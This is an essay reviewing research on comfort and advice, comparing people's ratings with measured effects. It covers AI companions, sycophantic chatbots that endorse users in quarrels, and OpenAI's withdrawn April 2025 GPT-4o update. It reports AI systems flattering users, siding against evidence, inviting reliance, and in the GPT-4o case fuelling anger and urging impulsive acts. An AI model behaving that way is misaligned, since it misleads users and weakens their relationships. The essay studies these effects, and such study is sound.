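*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) compared people's opinions of a supportive message with how they felt after reading it. The researchers asked 115 people, most of them students, to write for fifteen minutes about a very stressful event in their lives. They told about half to explore their deepest emotions and the others to write about consequences, challenges and positive thoughts.

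Some then read a reply that seemed to come from another participant but was one of two fixed texts. The sympathetic text said the experience must have been intense, and that the writer had been through something similar and understood how it felt. The reframing text expressed admiration for how the person had dealt with the situation and said they would know better how to handle such a thing in future. A third group got no reply.

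People rated the two replies about equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, giving the sympathetic one 3.21 out of 5 and the reframing one 3.17. But among those who had written about their emotions, negative emotion averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the reframing reply, 2.35 after the sympathetic one and 2.19 after no reply. The sympathetic reply therefore did no measurable good, and the ratings did not reflect this. Neither reply made a difference for people who had already looked for a positive side while writing.

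Batenburg and Das also found that people's ratings of the reply they got were almost unrelated to how distressed they were afterwards (r = .09). This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured distress only once, after the reply. Suppose one woman's distress falls from 5 to 3.5 and she rates the reply highly, while another's stays at 2 and she gives it a middling score. Both ratings reflect relief accurately, yet the higher one comes from the more distressed woman. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to replies.

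The study also had only 54 people write about their emotions, about 18 for each kind of reply. When Batenburg and Das adjusted for how serious each person's topic was, the evidence that a reply's effect depended on how the person had written narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). They also used only one text of each type, so the difference may come from a detail of the wording. For example, the reframing text praised its reader and the sympathetic text did not, so some of the apparent benefit of a new perspective may come from the pleasure of being complimented.

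### What sympathy is good for

Sympathy is still worth offering in light of these experiments, because relief and closeness are valuable even if they don't last. A painkiller that lets someone sleep is useful although it heals nothing. Less distress is also not always better, since few people would want a friend to talk them out of most of their grief within two days of a funeral.

Reframing can also hurt. Batenburg and Das cite a study in which cancer patients found empathy, concern and physical presence helpful, and criticism and attempts to play down the illness unhelpful. If someone reframes a father's death by saying "At least you had him for so long", his daughter may hear only that she should be less sad. Nils and Rimé themselves suggest that sympathy may be best just after a bad experience, when people cling to their first view of it, and reframing later. Their participants had watched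 a film about strangers, which is probably much easier to reframe than one's own loss.

The communication researcher Brant Burleson had a broader idea of good comfort, calling a message person-centred to the extent that it acknowledges a distressed person's feelings and point of view, elaborates on them and treats them as legitimate. "There are plenty of other jobs" scores low, while "You worked towards that for two years, so of course it hurts. What is the worst part?" scores high and also gives the person something to think about. In a 1998 chapter, Burleson and Daena Goldsmith argued that comforting works because the conversation helps people reappraise what happened.

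If that is right, the experiments separate sympathy from reframing too sharply. Nils and Rimé forbade listeners who offered only warmth to express any opinion on the film, though real friends seldom hold back their opinions. Batenburg and Das tried to make their two texts equally person-centred, but their sympathetic text had to fit any story, so it could not mention anything its reader had written. We therefore can't learn much from either experiment about a friend who listens closely and then helps.

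Sympathy does the most damage when it keeps a problem going. The psychologist Amanda Rose gave the name co-rumination to a habit in which friends go over the same problem repeatedly, speculate about it and dwell on how bad it feels. In 2007 she and two colleagues reported on 813 schoolchildren whom they had followed for six months. Among girls, more co-rumination predicted closer friendships and also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among boys, it predicted only the closer friendships. The study was observational, and girls who were becoming depressed may simply have had more to discuss. But if the talking was partly responsible, each girl could honestly have rated every conversation highly, because her friend did understand her and they did grow closer. (If the problem is a quarrel, sympathy can also turn into taking sides, which raises questions about advice.)

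People don't always prefer sympathy. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) quotes one user who was glad of a chatbot's validation because it confirmed that they hadn't missed anything, and another who wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me."

### Comfort from an AI system

Researchers have begun to repeat the comparison between sympathy and reframing with support from AI systems. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, asked 389 adults to read about an everyday setback, such as an unanswered message, and a gloomy thought about it. Participants then read feedback that an AI system had drafted and the researchers had edited. Sympathetic feedback reduced negative feelings more than feedback that asked for evidence,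 contrary to what Batenburg and Das's result would suggest. The questioning feedback led people to write better alternatives to the gloomy thought. Feedback that sympathised first and questioned afterwards reduced belief in the thought the most. The setbacks were imagined, so participants may have had less distress for sympathy to relieve.

In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026), 380 adults recalled a mild, recent disappointment or worry of their own, then exchanged three messages with one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions acknowledged the feeling. One then helped the person reinterpret the event and choose a step to take. The other repeatedly reassured the person and encouraged them to return to the chatbot for comfort. Distress fell by about the same amount in both groups.

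A few minutes later, everyone read about another setback and dealt with it without the chatbot. People who had practised reinterpreting recovered slightly more, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. People who had received reassurance were readier to rely on the AI in future, as might be expected, since it had invited them to return. Wang had chosen the two versions partly because pilot readers judged them comparable in general quality. The experiment therefore shows that two kinds of comfort that seem similar in quality can have different effects later in the same sitting, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

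People's ratings of AI comfort also depend on who they believe wrote it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies did equally well. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which researchers gave people only AI-written replies and labelled them at random as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but the more they suspected that an AI had edited those replies, the less empathetic they found them.

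In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 55 people rated the support they got from a chat with what they thought was a human counsellor, then rated it again after learning that it was a chatbot. Their average rating fell from 7.12 to 6.61, close to the 6.34 that another group gave after knowing from the start. Part of the fall may come from the procedure, because people asked to rate the same conversation again after such news may feel expected to change their minds.

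If the fall is real, whether it shows prejudice against machines depends on what the raters wanted from the conversation. If they wanted only relief, prejudice is a fair description, because the label came after the conversation and could not change any relief they had already felt. But if they also wanted somebody to understand them, they had now learned that no human being had, so their first rating was too high and the second corrected it. The label can therefore distort a rating of relief while improving a rating of closeness.

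Some people feel comforted even when they know the comfort comes from an AI. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man says he felt cared for and listened to although he wasn't talking to a human. A 20-year-old man whose father had died says he opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden. Both knew that an AI was replying, so learning more about the source would give them no reason to withdraw their approval. We can't tell from their approval whether they recovered any sooner.

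### Weeks of company

Trials that last weeks can show whether people who like talking to an AI system also become happier or less lonely. In the largest trial discussed here, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

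Kirk and colleagues aimed to separate liking, which is how pleasant an experience is, from wanting, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer much enjoys.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to find the cold versions more engaging. But users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. People found moderately warm versions the most appealing and the warmest slightly off-putting.

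After four weeks, emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was the same whether people had used the relationship-seeking or the cold versions, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The samples were large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. The relationship-seeking versions did improve people's mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but that benefit also faded.

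The trial mainly compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it provides less evidence on whether either is better than no chatbot. The sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and it may be no more worrying than the sadness people feel when a good evening class ends. Most participants had not sought comfort, so a lonelier group might have gained more.

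People liked the relationship-seeking versions better than the cold ones but did not find them more helpful. They rated conversations about their emotions about 4 points less helpful than conversations about politics, and after a month the people who had talked about their emotions had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). In both comparisons, helpfulness ratings agreed with the wellbeing measures, while ratings of liking did not. This suggests that raters may know more about what is good for them than their enjoyment shows, though two comparisons can't establish a rule.

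Two smaller trials compared a chatbot with another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but users who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. Here again, people's own accounts of an effect were more striking than the average change on the scales.

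*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), an account from the University of British Columbia, describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal, but only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Li's thesis on the same experiment, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), notes that the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

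Ruo-Ning Li, the lead researcher, thinks the students who talked to Sam may have lacked someone who needed their support in return. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam. If Li is right, even honest ratings of Sam's replies would not have revealed the problem, because the replies were not at fault. UBC adds that first-year students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

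Evidence on longer-term effects is mixed and depends on the kind of system. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. More sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for the many users who dropped out, but they had no control group, and people may have turned to the chatbot because their social lives were already shrinking.

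Systems built for psychological support have done better. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 university students to twelve weeks of an AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list. The AI programme reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing more than either alternative, and the advantage remained three months later. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, finds that therapeutic chatbots are supported by more randomised trials than companions are.

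People can like a chatbot that also helps them recover. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with either a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup or an app that only asked survey questions. The chatbot brought a sustained reduction in distress. Its users also found it much more empathic than the other group found the app, and were more willing to recommend it (7.92 out of 10 against 5.80). But a survey app is a weak comparison. A harder test would be whether users also prefer this chatbot to one that only sympathises with them.

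## Advice: when feeling good is not the point

Comfort is meant to make someone feel better, but when a man asks about apologising to his sister, good advice might leave him ashamed and bad advice might delight him. His approval is therefore only evidence that the advice is good, not part of what makes it good, and it is weak evidence unless good advice tends to please him more than bad advice does.

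The argument seems less convincing for choices that depend on taste. Suppose he asks which of two flats to rent and is delighted when the adviser suggests the one by the river. Whether this is a good choice depends partly on how much he will like living there. His delight at the advice is only a forecast of that, and it may be wrong, for example if the cellar floods in February.

### Advice that nobody can bear to hear

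People seldom follow advice they can't bear to hear. A doctor may be right to tell a smoker to quit, but her advice achieves nothing if she scolds him so harshly that he never comes back. If advice is supposed to lead to good decisions, the listener's feelings still seem to affect whether it succeeds.

Suppose 100 people each owe someone an apology. If a harsh adviser tells them so, 20 apologise. If a kind adviser does, 60 apologise, so kindness is a merit of the advice. But if an equally kind adviser tells all 100 that they did nothing wrong, 90 happily leave it at that, and kindness has made bad advice more effective too. The listeners' pleasure is therefore a sign of how likely they are to follow the advice, but not of whether following it will do any good.

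The objection is right about the manner of advice. An adviser can be patient and respectful whatever the answer, so the man could enjoy the manner of a reply even if it told him to apologise. He can enjoy the verdict only if the adviser takes his side. Rating a reply higher for its pleasing manner rewards something that helps good advice work, but rating it higher for a pleasing verdict rewards advisers for agreeing with him.

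An adviser's manner can change the verdict a person hears. The adviser may express a criticism with so much sympathy that the person leaves believing he was right. Asking him afterwards what the advice was would reveal this.

Comparisons of AI systems often don't separate how a system speaks from what it concludes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed an independent version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told two others to be agreeable, one of them extremely so, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The independent version ended with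 the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60% and the most agreeable version 9%. Yet participants rated the independent version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable one 4.47, and they were less satisfied with the independent version than with any of the others.

Naveed and Fain accept that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The question about the working week has no known correct answer, so participants couldn't prefer a false answer to a true one. In a second study, 198 people revised emails after getting feedback from one of the four versions. Independent feedback prompted people to add more words, but the quality of the final emails did not differ measurably across versions.

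### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The first tested the tone of AI advice separately from its verdict. In it, 804 people each imagined being in one of four quarrels taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. In all four, the readers had decided against the person asking. Participants then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the forum. Each kind of reply came in a warm, informal version and a neutral, machine-like one.

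The second experiment, with 801 people, used only the neutral replies. Some participants believed a person had written them, and others believed an AI system had. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight exchanges with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. The Decoder, a technology news site, shows two of these conversations, about a user who had not invited a sibling to something. One chatbot praised the user's efforts to communicate, while the other called the exclusion unjustified and asked the user to consider the sibling's point of view.

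The table compares participants whose conduct the reply endorsed with those whose conduct it criticised.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed human or AI source | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, their belief that they were in the right averaged about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after endorsement, on opposite sides of the midpoint. In the live conversations, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, and willingness to repair the relationship differed by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

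Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the first two experiments, the replies they preferred contradicted the forum. If the forum was right, anyone who used these ratings to choose between the two kinds of advice would have picked the worse one.

A warm style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were right, whether they wanted to make amends, or how highly they rated the reply's quality. This suggests that the reply's verdict pleased them more than its warmth did, although the experiment could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower than those who thought a human had, but it influenced them no less.

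Part of the explanation may be that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, as Cheng and colleagues found. The replies also had more influence on people who thought the source was objective, and participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective" or "fair". Stanford (2026), in an account of the research, shows how siding with someone can sound impartial. A user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Someone who takes this for a neutral opinion will see no reason to discount how good it feels to read.

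Telling people about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw a banner that also stated the harm this can do. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Similarly, a shop's flattery can leave customers with a favourable attitude towards the shop even when they know why it is flattering them.

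### Neutral advice and no advice

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism. They had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The two-point gap could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Similarly, the ratings may show that people punish criticism more than they reward agreement.

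The forum's verdicts are also a debatable standard, since its readers hear only one side and may share the outlook of a particular group. In the third experiment, nobody had judged the quarrels independently, and some participants were presumably right to refuse to apologise.

The same caution applies to the survey of 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues ran before the experiments. On posts where the forum had condemned the writer, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51% of the time. The human rate was 0%, but only because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned. Their comparison on general requests for advice doesn't have this problem. In that comparison, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than people did.

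Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond in real social situations, where people are often sycophantic too. Meng added that making AI systems less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic.

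In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the system to play, and that users often want an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They had chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel because people often see AI systems as neutral, and they got similar results when online workers judged the posts. It remains an open question whether friends would agree with the user more or less often than these judges did. Even if friends were just as sycophantic as AI systems, that would not make the systems' advice any better.

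In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People generally preferred to take such matters to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of the difference, and greater certainty did not explain it. Some people who return to an agreeable adviser may therefore do so for comfort.

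Sycophantic advice can also be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without a chatbot, some after talking to an ordinary one, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

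The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot. It also made their errors smaller on questions with a right answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that it would drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people had neglected some of the opposing arguments, so hearing even a few of them made a difference.

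The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of this benefit. It left people about as far apart as they would have been without advice, and more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did. Participants rated it slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03), so their approval slightly favoured the better adviser. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that neither of their agreeable versions got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. People may already get about as much agreement as they want from ordinary chatbots.

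However, most people's self-respect doesn't depend on a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a question involves someone's identity or ego, as the question about the sister does.

### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

An agreeable adviser can mislead the man even if he has no vanity and weighs evidence perfectly, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows. The man states his guess, and the adviser offers examples chosen to fit it. The man takes them for a fair sample of the facts and treats each one as independent confirmation.

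Suppose he starts out thinking he was equally likely to have been in the right or in the wrong. His evidence is many small details from the evening. If he was in the right, 60% of them count in his favour, and if he was in the wrong, 40% do. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each favourable detail multiplies his odds of being in the right by 60/40, or 1.5, and each unfavourable detail divides them by 1.5.

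He was in the wrong. A friend who mentions 25 details at random will typically mention 10 in his favour and 15 against. Each of the five extra unfavourable details divides his odds of having been in the right by 1.5, leaving him about 12% confident that he was.

An agreeable adviser instead thinks of two details each time and mentions a favourable one if there is one. At least one is favourable 64% of the time, because the chance that both are unfavourable is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The man now typically hears 16 details in his favour and 9 against, so his odds are multiplied by 1.5 seven times and he ends up 94% confident. Every detail was true, and his only mistake was to assume that the adviser had picked them at random.

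He could correct for this if he knew exactly how the adviser chose which details to mention. A favourable detail would then multiply his odds by only about 1.3, because he would probably have heard one even if he was in the wrong. An unfavourable detail would cut them by more than half, because it would mean that the adviser had found no favourable one. The same 25 details would leave him only 5% confident. But users rarely know how selective an adviser is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 60% and 40% in its model. It simulated users who suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate it from the chatbot's replies. These users were less likely to become convinced of something false, but they remained vulnerable even when the chatbot stated only facts.

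Batista and Griffiths also prove that people who hear examples chosen to fit their own guesses get, on average, no closer to the truth. If 60 people out of 100 start out favouring one explanation and 40 favour another, roughly the same numbers will favour each at the end, but people will be more confident.

In a test of the idea, 557 people worked on a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and rated their confidence. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" will feel confirmed by 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was too narrow.

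Among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot did, about as few as with a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences. The group that learned the most lost the most confidence, and more of its members left before giving a final confidence rating. People might well have rated the ordinary chatbot higher on a feedback form.

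Compliments seem to have mattered less than the choice of examples, because a chatbot told to make people feel clever did no worse than the ordinary one (11.8% found the rule). Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that a chatbot's balance of arguments predicted its effect on people's choices better than its flattery did. Users may not notice when this kind of help goes wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a highly sycophantic assistant led novices to do poorly at debugging machine-learning programs, and most said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

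### Bad news and hard lessons

The same problem occurs in medicine. In 2012, Jane Weeks and colleagues reported on 1,193 patients who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung or colorectal cancer. Chemotherapy can prolong life at that stage but is very unlikely to cure the disease. Yet 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not understand that a cure was very unlikely. The odds of this misunderstanding were about 1.9 times as high among the third of patients who rated their doctors' communication best as among the third who rated it worst.

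Weeks and colleagues did not record what the doctors said, so we can't tell whether speaking plainly lowered a doctor's ratings. It may have, but a hopeful patient may also both rate a doctor generously and overestimate the chance of a cure.

In an experiment published in 2015, Kimberson Tanco and colleagues showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two short videos of a doctor talking to a patient with advanced disease. One doctor was more optimistic about further treatment than the other, but both made the same number of empathetic remarks. The patients rated the more optimistic doctor as more compassionate, and 57 preferred that doctor, while 22 preferred the other. The size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain, because the patients were watching someone else's consultation and tended to favour whichever video they saw second.

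The patients judged one doctor to be kinder even though the researchers had made the two doctors' manners as similar as they could. Pleasure at a verdict can apparently also affect ratings of manner, so a low score for compassion may partly reflect bad news.

Feelings can mislead people about advice and teaching even when nobody is flattering or reassuring them. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same material in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Some students heard a polished lecture while others worked through problems in small groups, and the two sets of students swapped methods for the next topic. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after working through problems, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. A good lecture is easy to follow, and students can mistake that ease for understanding.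 Solving problems makes them notice what they don't understand, which feels like learning less.

### Enjoying praise without believing it

People can sometimes tell the difference between what pleases them and what is true. In 1987, William Swann and three colleagues gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to students who had either a high or a low opinion of their own social abilities. Favourable feedback improved the mood of both groups. But the students judged its accuracy by how well it matched their view of themselves, so those with a low opinion of their abilities thought the criticism more accurate. A person can therefore enjoy a compliment without believing it, and asking whether advice is accurate may get a different answer from asking whether it was pleasant.

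But feedback that matches someone's opinion of himself may still be wrong. A student who wrongly thinks he is dull company will reject accurate praise. If the man already believes he treated his sister well, "You did nothing wrong" will seem both pleasant and accurate to him. Many people who ask for advice about a quarrel may be in his position. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues set up, participants rated how much they were in the right slightly above the midpoint, even after the chatbot had criticised them.

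Separating accuracy from pleasure also takes some thought. In later experiments, published by Swann and colleagues in 1990, people chose between someone who had evaluated them favourably and someone who had not. Those with a low opinion of themselves tended to choose the critic if they had time to think, but the admirer if they were in a hurry or had to keep a phone number in mind. Raters who work quickly may similarly respond to the pleasure of praise before considering whether the praise is true.

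### When pleasure is good evidence

Sometimes a person is pleased by the same thing that makes the advice good. Suppose a woman can't understand why her doctor has changed her tablets, and an adviser explains it so clearly that she is relieved. Her relief is evidence that the explanation was clear, because a muddled one would not have relieved her. It is only weak evidence that the explanation was correct, since a false one can be just as clear. A smooth explanation can also make people feel they understand when they don't, so her relief counts for more if she can now say which tablet to stop taking and when.

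A rater's pleasure is also better evidence that a reply is sound when its verdict was unwelcome. If the man gives five stars to a reply that clears him, we learn little about whether it is sound, because he would enjoy it either way. But suppose he would give five stars to 40% of sound replies that tell him to apologise, because they make him see what he did, and to only 10% of unsound ones. Then five stars for such a reply would multiply the odds that it is sound by four.

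The rater would have to be someone who hoped to hear that he was right. But the students with low opinions of themselves in Swann's research thought criticism was accurate because it matched what they already believed, and a rater like them might give five stars to a reproach he didn't deserve.

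## What pleased raters teach AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and launched it partly because users in a trial liked it.

### An update that users liked

The fullest account of what happened is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

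An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores one point higher than a flattering reply on the main signal and two points lower on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 85% and feedback 15%, the correction wins by 0.55 points. Raising the weight of feedback to 25% cuts the correction's lead to 0.25, and raising it again to 35% puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. The correction would still have won in a test of either change alone.

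Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the good test and trial results than to the testers' concerns, and launched the model.

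The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this because it counted the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-up whatever their quality, a more flattering model will also do better in the trial, however many users take part. The expert testers were also going by a feeling, but they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and were probably not asking it about their own quarrels and plans. Their unease turned out to be better evidence than the users'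 approval. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates had felt off and turned out fine, so it's unclear how often such unease is a false alarm.

The episode also doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its later account, it added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

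Research at Meta gives some reason to think that an AI system's memory of a user can make it more sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message from that user. The profile raised the rate at which the models agreed when they shouldn't by about 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Raters had no part in that increase, so a sycophantic answer doesn't always reflect what raters rewarded.

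### How strongly ratings favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had already examined whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the other features were equal.

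Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56 times in 100. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that defended it persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had not asked the questions themselves and had no internet access, so pleasure at being agreed with explains little of their preference for false answers. When they chose a false answer, they probably found it convincing or shared the misconception.

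The reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic system, had a similar problem. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for fuller answers.

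Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question with more data and a stricter definition, which counted agreement as a fault only if the user was wrong or the claim needed qualifying. They had an AI grader judge how far each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

They applied it to HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using an open website that compares models, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

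| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Sharma and colleagues tried to hold other features of the answers equal, but these figures don't, so part of each gap may come from agreeable answers being better in other ways. Agreeable answers often should win, because when a user says something true, an answer that supports it is usually better than one that disputes it.

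The next table breaks the gap down by the kind of claim the user made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

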